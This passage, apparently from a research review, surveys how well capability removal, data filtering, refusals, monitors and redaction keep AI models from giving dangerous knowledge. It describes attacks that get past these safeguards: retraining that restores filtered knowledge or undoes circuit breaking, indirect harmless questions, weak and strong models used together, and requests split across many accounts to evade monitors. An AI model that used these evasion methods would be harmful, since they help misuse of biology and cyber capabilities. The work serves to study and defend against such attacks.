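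Those results come from models of about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, with WMDP as the test, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training used. A large developer could afford to distil on more text, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so removing the capability beforehand would add little cost. These experiments do not show that the method would work as well on a leading model.

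### Putting dangerous knowledge where it can be deleted

Another approach begins before the model has learned anything. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, set aside a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject. The method, SGTM, treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as dangerous updates only the set-aside part.
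- Text labelled as safe trains the rest of the network with the set-aside part switched off, so that the model learns to manage without it.
- Text without a clear label trains the whole network.

After training, the developer sets the weights in the set-aside part to zero. The developer could also keep the full version for trusted users such as medical researchers.

The method's main advantage is that the labels need not be perfect. Once the set-aside part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update it too. In a test on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the set-aside part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would have been after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger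 models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, and measured how much biology text an attacker needed to restore its performance on biology to that of a model trained on the full dataset.

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
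| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The full model had seen about 137 million tokens of biology, 3.7 per cent of its 3.7 billion tokens of training text. The attacker needed about two-thirds of that amount, which is close to teaching the model the subject from scratch. No removal method is likely to do much better, because anyone with enough text can teach the subject to a model that never knew it.

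SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 to 6 per cent. The models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful scores, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted biology text. This measure may not reflect how useful the models would be to an attacker. The researchers expect SGTM, like filtering, to fail against a user who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

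### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

The best argument for imperfect removal is that safety may not require removal to be permanent. Deeb and Roger accept that making dangerous knowledge hard to reach may be enough. Rosati and colleagues present their proof as a limit on guarantees, which leaves open whether removal is useful in practice.

The argument is strongest for a model behind a company's service. In Che and colleagues' tests, attackers who could only send text had a much harder task. The company can also watch for repeated attempts. The argument has some force for open-weight models too, because many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A person who downloads a model and asks it a dangerous question on impulse may well give up.

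Sixteen training steps would hardly delay a determined attacker who knows how to fine-tune. Once one person publishes a restored model, everyone else needs only to find it. For a separate test, Che and colleagues downloaded a version of Llama 3 that somebody had already fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The developer therefore has to deter the most capable person willing to share a restored model, rather than the average user.

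Removing a capability from an open-weight model gives useful protection if restoring it takes more resources than the attackers in the threat model have, and if they have no easier source, such as a restored copy or an equally capable unedited model. Methods that make relearning a capability take nearly as many resources as learning it the first time come closest to meeting the first condition, but their developers have shown this only on small models. Few outsiders can check whether the models people download meet that condition, because the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests, as Casper and colleagues found.

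## Does filtering the training data help if the user supplies the missing text?

Developers who remove a subject after training can never be sure what is left in the weights. Filtering avoids this problem, since a model cannot store text it was never trained on. In *Position*, an essay on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, Ball and Hackemann (2026) state that a model cannot produce information missing from its original training unless someone teaches it the information later or supplies it in the prompt.

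An attacker who has the missing text can retrain the model on it or paste it into the conversation. So far, filtering has worked much better against retraining than against pasting.

### Filtering out a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested both. Their filter looked for text related to biological threats, in three steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their key terms.
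2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent contained fewer than two of them and stayed in without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the remaining documents. Those that scored above a threshold were dropped.

Searching for words takes little computing, and the classifier had to process only one document in twelve. It used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

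O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more key terms. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage, which gives more weight to specialist text. The weak version filtered the main stage the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 5 per cent. Both versions dropped many harmless documents, because the researchers preferred losing those to missing dangerous ones.

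The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models on the WMDP biology questions, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on that test. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

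O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering would work as well against bad behaviour as against scientific knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Scientific facts are precise and appear in few documents, but a model needs no special knowledge to be rude.

### Retraining a filtered model

In the first test, the attacker had the model's weights and a large collection of text on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on this text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as those protected by the best methods applied after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, but it did not improve the filtered models'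 scores. One would expect this result if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the whole attack costs less than $100 in rented computing if the attacker already has the text.

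Obtaining the missing text may be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But an attacker with the right text might need less of it. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, describes retraining one of the filtered models on 130 million tokens. Leaving out the most influential tenth of the tokens set the model back 21 times as much as leaving out a random tenth. The figure of 305 million tokens may therefore overstate how much text a well-informed attacker would need.

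### The open-book test

For the second attack, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. The model being tested saw only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and saw the abstract as well in the open-book version.

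The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book test. The filtered models had never learned the facts in training, but they could read them in the supplied text. A filter that removed the ability to read would leave a model useless for everything else.

Adding circuit breaking closed much of this gap. Models with both defences tended not to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination was also more robust when the attacker put worked examples in the prompt or interfered with the model's activations. But no defence withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then gave it the abstract, probably because retraining undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract then supplies what the filter removed.

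O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology, rather than only withholding the real information. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false documents gave the models enough familiarity with the subject to improve their guesses.

### Would someone with the passage still need the model?

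In defence of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the missing passage may gain little from the model, because he could read the passage himself. If the model finds it with a search tool, he could have used the same tool.

This is convincing for questions like those in the open-book test, which the researchers designed to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. Other tasks are still hard when the user has the text. A patient who has the report of a drug trial can look up which drug worked better, but he may need much more help to decide whether the result applies to someone with failing kidneys who takes four other medicines.

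Suppose that 80 people out of 100 can find a certain technical paper, but only 10 of them can carry out the work it describes. If a model that has been given the paper can guide another 30 through the work, the number who succeed rises from 10 to 40, even though the model supplied none of the missing text. The open-book test cannot show how often this would happen, because it measures only whether a model can find an answer in a passage. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also unsuited to a harder test, since they had not been trained to follow instructions and were weaker than other open models of their size.

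The search-tool argument also assumes the person knows what to look for. An AI agent can read hundreds of papers and pick out the relevant one, which a newcomer to the subject might not recognise.

The gap could be useful when a company runs the model on its own machines, because the company could keep the dangerous material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Everyone else would get the filtered model alone. This wouldn't stop users who already have the text from pasting it in, so the company would also need to screen what people send. Neither safeguard is possible for a model that people have downloaded.

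### Filtering words instead of documents

If an article about growing vegetables indoors contains one sentence about food poisoning, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the sentence or discard the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They mention GPT-2 as an old example of why short passages matter. It was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from the phrases quoted in them.

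Rathi and Radford chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

When placeholders replaced the medical tokens, an unfiltered model would need 1/7,000 of the computing used for the largest filtered model (1.8 billion parameters) to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were removed, it would need about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but not of unrelated subjects.

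Token filtering also made retraining harder. Restoring the largest model's performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after the removal method RMU, compared with only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. These gains depend on a good classifier, since even a small rise in its error rate made the filter much less effective. Developers can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more useful knowledge.

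The experiment also hints that filtered models may struggle to apply what a user supplies. When a question contained medical terms, the models repeated them but almost always used them wrongly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. But a term helps much less than a full explanation, and these models are tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a missing subject from a few examples supplied by a search tool.

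### A hundred thousand tokens or 300 million?

A model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge of the filtered subject but can still learn it later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make that learning harder. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that lowered the probability the model assigned to the most medical of the removed documents.

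They then retrained each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
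| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, reaching 20 times the figure for document filtering. It had little effect on general text but did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that even 2.09 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.01 per cent of the model's training data.

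The figure of 0.10 million tokens for document filtering, about the length of a novel, is far smaller than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues reported the length of an attack and judged its success by whether the model could answer questions about biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers.

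The attacker's model was trained and tested on PubMed papers, while the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages. This gave the attacker's model an advantage unrelated to medical knowledge, because a model can probably get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style before it learns much medicine. Shilov and colleagues' small filtered model had no such advantage, since all its text came from Wikipedia, and it needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up.

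The models also differed in size and training. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was trained on about 21 billion tokens, and those in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion. As a share of the original training, the amounts of added text are about 0.0005 per cent and 0.055 per cent, so the gap shrinks from a factor of 3,000 to about 110. A small model also learns less medicine, so the filtered version has less to catch up on.

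A developer therefore cannot use either figure to estimate what it would take for a model to gain a dangerous ability. The lower figure measures how soon a small model can predict text on a subject missing from its training data, and the higher one applies to a particular set of questions and collection of documents.

### Facts the model can work out

Filtering may also fail even if the attacker supplies nothing, because the model may be able to infer a missing fact from the text that remains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with a harmless fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement said that City 50337 was Paris, and no single distance was enough to identify it. Across five cities disguised this way, the model named the right city 56 per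 cent of the time on average, without being allowed to reason in writing. It could also pick out a typical food from the right country.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. Even so, the researchers thought that the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge from clues in their training data. The training data in the experiments contained little except the clues, whereas real clues would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents, and the inference would be much more complex.

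Later studies have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about data they meet later. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-takers without being told that they were. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to combine several facts without writing out the steps, but only with a great deal of training data.

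Current models usually write out their steps, which makes such inferences easier but may also make them easier to detect. Rathi and Radford argue that a model with no knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give a company's monitoring systems much more to examine. This monitoring helps only while the company is running the model.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

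Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, so that the model would be of little use for designing dangerous viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this exclusion held by retraining the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses and testing it on others. When the test virus was closely related to those in the retraining data, 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one specialised chip, were enough for the model to predict its genome about as well as the harmless sequences from its original training. Retraining helped much less with more distant relatives. In one family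 of viruses, 1,000 steps improved the predictions by only about 20 per cent, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. They compared its rankings with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Retraining raised the average score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an older model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. The original Evo 2 may already have had some of this ability, because simple classifiers that read its activations could predict the effects of mutations about as well as the unfiltered model. The classifiers had learned from several thousand measurements, so an attacker would need similar data.

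Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without data filtering, so they trained pairs of models on protein sequences, one with viral proteins and one without, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that the models trained on unfiltered data had predicted best.

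Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Larger models cost more to retrain, but even the largest took less than $80 of computing. These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that no one yet knows how the scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

When they removed only some families of viruses, the models did worse on those families and about as well as before on the rest, which suggests that a model needs data from a family to become good at predicting it. Wei and colleagues' difficulty with distant relatives also suggests this. Restricting access to the data could therefore protect a filtered model, because an attacker without the sequences would have trouble replacing them. It is too late to do this for most known viruses, because their sequences are already public.

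## Can refusals stop someone who knows which harmless questions to ask?

Unlike data filtering and capability removal, refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Companies often add filters, usually smaller models that screen customers' requests and the main model's replies. An attacker whose direct request fails can still ask for related facts that the company allows the model to share, and work out the rest.

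### What the usual tests count

Researchers mostly test refusals and filters with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model give an answer its developer trained it to withhold. Some tests check whether the reply opens with an agreeable phrase, and others have a second model score how harmful it is. Both kinds of test give a yes-or-no result on whether the reply is forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call someone who wants a forbidden reply a security adversary, and a model is secure against this adversary if it never produces one.

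They contrast him with the inferential attacker, who wants to learn the forbidden answer and doesn't care whether the model ever states it. His success is measured by what he believes at the end. A model can pass every jailbreak test and still fail to stop him, because each reply he uses is one the company permits. Alice's employer learned her diagnosis in much the same way, from two hospital tables that didn't state it.

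Refusals work best against attackers who know the least about the subject, because an attacker who asks only harmless questions has to know which facts bear on the forbidden answer and recognise what the replies imply. A specialist already has much of this knowledge, while a novice may ask questions that lead nowhere, or ask the forbidden question outright and get a refusal.

### Measuring what the attacker learned

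Glukhov and colleagues turn the change in the attacker's belief in the right answer into a leakage score. With natural logarithms (ln), it is

leakage = final belief × ln(final belief ÷ initial belief)

| Initial belief | Final belief | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

The first attacker was guessing among four options, and the second already had a good idea of the answer. They end equally well informed, but the first exchange scores three times as much as the second. The last two rows show why the formula multiplies by the final belief. Belief rose ninefold in both, so the logarithm alone would score both 2.20, even though the attacker in the last row still has almost no idea of the answer.

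The score measures only what the model added. This suits a company that wants to know whether its model made matters worse, since the second attacker would have been 60 per cent sure without it. But harm may depend on how sure the attacker ends up. Suppose attackers act only once they are 80 per cent sure, because a failed attempt is expensive. One attacker goes from 25 to 70 per cent sure, which scores 0.72, and does nothing. Another goes from 70 to 90 per cent, which scores only 0.23, and attacks. A company that ranked these exchanges by leakage would worry more about the first, even though only the second led to an attack, so it also needs to know the final belief.

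Adding the scores from separate conversations also does not give the total leakage. An attacker who had both of those exchanges in turn would go from 0.25 to 0.9, a leakage of 1.15, but the two scores add up to 0.95.

### Six questions per attempt

In the 2024 version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues took questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and kept the 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. The target was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with filters on its inputs and outputs. The attacker was a much smaller model that could ask it up to six questions per attempt. For comparison, the researchers also used PAIR, a jailbreak method in which the attacker's model keeps rewriting the forbidden request. The table shows average leakage with its standard error, and how many times per attempt the filters raised a flag.

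| Attack | Attacker's model | Biology leakage | Chemistry leakage | Flags (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect questions | Mistral-7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Indirect questions | Llama-8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama-8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

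Indirect questions leaked more in all four comparisons and set off the filters less often. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in three, but the difference for Mistral-7B on chemistry could easily be due to chance. The leakage scores are best compared with one another, since the paper's definition doesn't specify the base of the logarithm.

The version published in 2025 used 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, four target models and three attackers. Indirect questions again did better on average, even against a model treated with the removal method RMU. This is weaker evidence against removal than it seems, because the researchers lacked the resources to tune RMU for this model. It still scored 44 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so plenty of knowledge remained to be extracted.

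When the attack failed, it was usually because the attacker's model had asked poor questions. Some left out context that the other model needed, and some just repeated the forbidden question. The answer to a few WMDP questions is a single number, which is hard to infer from anything else. The attackers were small models from 2024, and current ones should ask better questions. But the test gave the attackers four possible answers to choose from, which is substantial side information that a real attacker may not have. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much today's models would leak.

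### A cap on leakage

A developer could try to limit leakage directly. Glukhov and colleagues propose capping the average leakage at ε, whichever harmless-looking questions the attacker asks. As with Pufferfish, the developer has to list the attackers, their priors and the harmful questions. The cap is looser than differential privacy's because the average can stay low even if an occasional reply leaks a lot.

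The simplest way to meet the cap is to withhold some answers at random. The model replies with probability

t = ε ÷ (largest average leakage from one answer)

or always, if that largest leakage is already below ε. Suppose that the worst question would leak 0.5 on average and ε is 0.1. The model then answers one question in five and returns a blank to the rest. Honest users get the same blanks, so on average they lose four-fifths of the model's usefulness.

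The caps also add up across questions, much as epsilons do in differential privacy. Replies to six questions, each capped at 0.1, could leak 0.6 in total, and more if the replies depend on one another in ways that the right answer does not explain. To keep the total at 0.1, the model could answer only one question in thirty.

A cleverer method might withhold less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method. What an honest user can expect to learn about his own question is at most the sum of three amounts:

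- the cap, ε
- the uncertainty that someone who knew the forbidden answer would still have about the user's question
- whatever the reply does to make an attacker surer of a permitted answer.

A pharmacist who asks which two medicines are dangerous together needs the same fact as a poisoner. Anyone who knew the poisoner's answer would also know hers, so she can learn little more than the cap allows. A user who asks about something unrelated to the forbidden answer loses much less under a well-designed method. The limit would therefore mainly affect people whose legitimate work is close to the dangerous subject.

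The guarantee also depends on which attackers are on the list. If the list includes an expert who lacks one harmless fact, revealing that fact counts as a large leak, and the model must usually withhold it from everyone. The guarantee does not cover this expert if he is left off the list. Finding the worst case also requires searching through combinations of questions, which soon becomes impractical as the number of questions grows.

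### Models that are safe separately

Developers usually test one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker with two. The first is strong but refuses harmful requests, and the second has no safeguards but is too weak to do the harmful task alone. A tester could therefore pass both. As Glukhov and colleagues describe the result, the pair could complete much of a task such as writing malicious code. The strong model supplied difficult but harmless parts, and the weak one adapted them for a harmful purpose.

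Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) object in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that these early experiments used tasks that strong models do not refuse. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of WMDP questions when asked directly, so an attacker had no need to ask indirectly. When a model was willing to answer, indirect questions gave worse results than direct ones.

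The researchers therefore built a harder test. A language model wrote thousands of questions, and the researchers kept a question only if weak models got it wrong, safety-trained models refused it, and several strong models without such refusals agreed on the answer. About 1 per cent met all three conditions, which left 50 biology questions. The researchers treated the agreed answers as correct, so a few may be wrong. The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that did little better than chance on its own, and it could make 12 requests per question. The table shows how often the attacker got the right answer from each strong model, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

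| Strong model | Asking directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

On the first three models, jailbreaks worked about as well as indirect questions, or not much worse. GPT-5 resisted direct requests and jailbreaks far better than the others, but the attacker still got half the answers from it through indirect questions, compared with about a quarter expected from guessing among four options. These models are no longer the latest, but the GPT-5 result suggests that better refusals may not stop an attacker who asks indirect questions.

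Brown and colleagues obtained the results for indirect questions with a version of Qwen they had trained to ask better questions. Before this training, Qwen's success rate was 45.3 per cent with GPT-5 and 52.0 per cent with o3. The training did not improve Qwen's answers when it worked without a strong model, so the gain came from its choice of questions.

Attackers who already knew more gained less from GPT-5's help. A larger open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered 68 per cent of the questions alone and 78 per cent with help, while Qwen3-235B answered 73 per cent either way. Both still finished well ahead of the small model. A company that looked only at what GPT-5 had added would worry more about the small model. A weak model is only a rough stand-in for an uninformed person, which is one reason developers also run uplift trials with human volunteers.

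### Watching a customer's whole history

If no single question is suspicious, a company can look at many together. Brown and colleagues first measured how well a filter, Llama Guard, could judge questions one at a time. Given one question from a forbidden task and one from a task that models normally answer, it rated the one from the forbidden task as more suspicious 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. For jailbreaks, the figure was 71 per cent. Training the filter on examples of both attacks raised the figures to 76 and 89 per cent.

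They then built a monitor that keeps the 30 most suspicious questions from a customer's history and has a language model judge them as a group. Keeping the most suspicious questions, rather than the latest, stops an attacker from hiding a few useful questions behind hundreds of ordinary ones. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 71 to 86 per cent.

The monitor still raised far too many false alarms. When Brown and colleagues set it to catch 90 per cent of attacks, between 81 and 87 per cent of its flags were wrong, depending on how many ordinary questions the attackers had mixed in. Judging each question separately was worse, with more than 98 per cent of flags wrong when only one in a hundred of an attacker's questions served the harmful task. A company could send flagged accounts to human reviewers, but it could hardly close them all.

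### Many accounts

That monitor also relies on each attacker keeping to one account. Attackers do open several, although this takes effort and a company may notice the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. The company combined evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts.

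*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to detect distributed attacks while they are under way. It groups similar requests from all customers and, when a group looks suspicious enough, uses a language model to judge whether the requests belong to one operation. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests. To test it, the researchers had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, direct several copies of GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security exercises, but with this help it solved 37 to 40 per cent.

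The researchers hid these attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, the new monitor caught 65.8 per cent of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught 55 per cent at the same rate of false refusals. Both monitors did better when the ratio was 10 to 1.

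The gain is real, but false alarms are still a problem. For every 272 harmful conversations in the 100-to-1 test, there were 27,200 harmless ones, of which the monitor would have wrongly interrupted about 400. At that rate, a company with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt nearly 15,000 of them. Six people who knew fully how the monitor worked also spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They exposed weaknesses that led to improvements. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused similar attempts under different accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that such monitoring helps but does not solve the problem.

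*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to recognise requests that serve the same harmful purpose, regardless of which accounts send them. In its first tests, the system detected more than 76 per cent of harmful purposes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests.

Four months later, a paper with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), was much less hopeful. It compares two cases in which three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a program. In the first, the accounts belong to three strangers. In the second, they belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, and only he knows that the accounts are all his. The company receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order in both cases, and the model's replies are the same too, so any monitor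 must treat the two cases alike.

If the company cannot tell the attacker's requests from honest ones, it can stop him only by refusing honest customers too. Suppose he needs four pieces of information, and ten honest customers also ask for each one. The company has to withhold only one piece to stop him, but it then refuses ten of the 40 honest requests. If it refuses that piece only half the time, it stops half of the attacks and turns away five honest customers on average.

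Sun and colleagues studied 91 programming tasks that models refuse, although the models supply the 365 pieces that make up those tasks. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. If every honest customer also used a new account, even an ideal monitor that identified exactly what each request was for would have to refuse 17.5 per cent of the harmless requests to stop every attack. If honest customers had long-standing accounts and only the attacker's were new, the figure would fall to about 0.8 per cent. But those refusals stop every attack only if the attacker gets one try at each piece. Even when only his accounts are new, he would succeed 37 per cent of the time with two tries and 92 per cent with sixteen.

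Real monitors did worse. Sun and colleagues allowed them to refuse at most 1 per cent of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. On kinds of task new to the monitors, those that stayed within both limits let through at least 99 per cent of attacks on the first try and all of them on the second. TwinGate and a version of Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor blocked no attacks within the limits. One monitor cut the attack success rate to 2.5 per cent, but only by refusing 65 per cent of harmless requests for the same pieces.

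The two sets of results differ largely because the harmless traffic was different. Brown and colleagues used ordinary conversations, which seldom resembled the attacks, while Sun and colleagues deliberately included honest customers who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. When such customers were scarce, about one for each of the attacker's requests, the best monitor within the limits held attackers to a 40 per cent success rate on the first try, but the rate reached 84 per cent by the fifth. Public data do not show how common these customers are on a real service, so neither result gives the success rate a company should expect.

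Sun and colleagues also simulated a monitor that knew who would receive each answer. It stopped every attack without refusing any honest request. A company could approximate that knowledge by checking identities or payment details. It could also make repeated attempts harder by limiting new accounts or charging for them. These measures would burden honest customers too, and some would lose access because they could not or would not identify themselves.

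## What does redaction hide from a reader who knows part of the answer?

Redaction withholds particular details, such as a patient's name or an account number, whereas refusal training covers whole categories of request. Organisations either delete or mask identifying details before they release a text, or give a language model a secret along with its other material and instruct the model not to reveal it. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of how well AI agents can identify people in anonymised text, describes automatic masking of names and other explicit identifiers as standard practice for large releases.

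The usual check for both is to search the output for the secret. This assumes the reader has no outside knowledge. Suppose a court masks a city's name in a ruling but leaves the rest of the sentence, so that the applicant lives in "[masked], the westernmost city in Germany". A search for "Aachen" finds nothing, yet anyone with a map can identify the city.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no rule can fix this in ordinary prose, because whether a detail is private depends on context that masking software does not have. On this view, sanitising a text removes specified information and lowers the risk by an unknown amount, but does not justify claiming that the text preserves privacy.

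### Three facts about a patient

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much a partly informed reader could learn from sanitised text. They used patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. Their attacker knows three facts from a person's original record, reworded so that he cannot search for the same phrases. He looks for the sanitised record that best fits them. A language model then scores how much of the original record's information he could get from that match.

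The table shows how often he found the right record and how much of the original information he recovered. Azure's tool is a commercial Microsoft product that detects and masks personal details. In the last method, GPT-4o goes through the text three times, each time guessing personal attributes such as age and occupation and then removing the clues.

| Method | Patients: right record | Patients: information | Chats: right record | Chats: information |
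|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitising | 92% | 85% | 97% | 85% |
| Azure's tool | 79% | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-4o removes details and rewords | 70% | 67% | 74% | 62% |
| GPT-4o guesses and removes | 54% | 47% | 65% | 54% |

The three facts alone would have given him about 20 per cent of the information in the patient records and 35 per cent in the chats, so most of what he learned came from the sanitised text.

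Ordinary keyword matching, without AI, was enough to find the right patient 61 per cent of the time after Azure's tool had masked the records, and the right chat 73 per cent of the time.

A common test based on shared words gave very different results. The patient records scored 73 per cent private after masking, but the untouched originals scored 71 per cent. The reworded facts shared so few words with the right record that the test often compared them with the wrong one.

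The 74 per cent figure is a share of information, not of people, and much of it is medical detail that a publisher would want to keep for research. The share of records found is a better measure of the danger, and it depends on which facts the attacker knows. When he knew the first three facts in a patient's record, usually age, sex and main complaint, he found 62 per cent of the records masked by Azure's tool. When he knew the last three, often laboratory results, he found 82 per cent. A neighbour is more likely to know the first three. He would also have to know that his target was in the data, as the target always was in the experiment.

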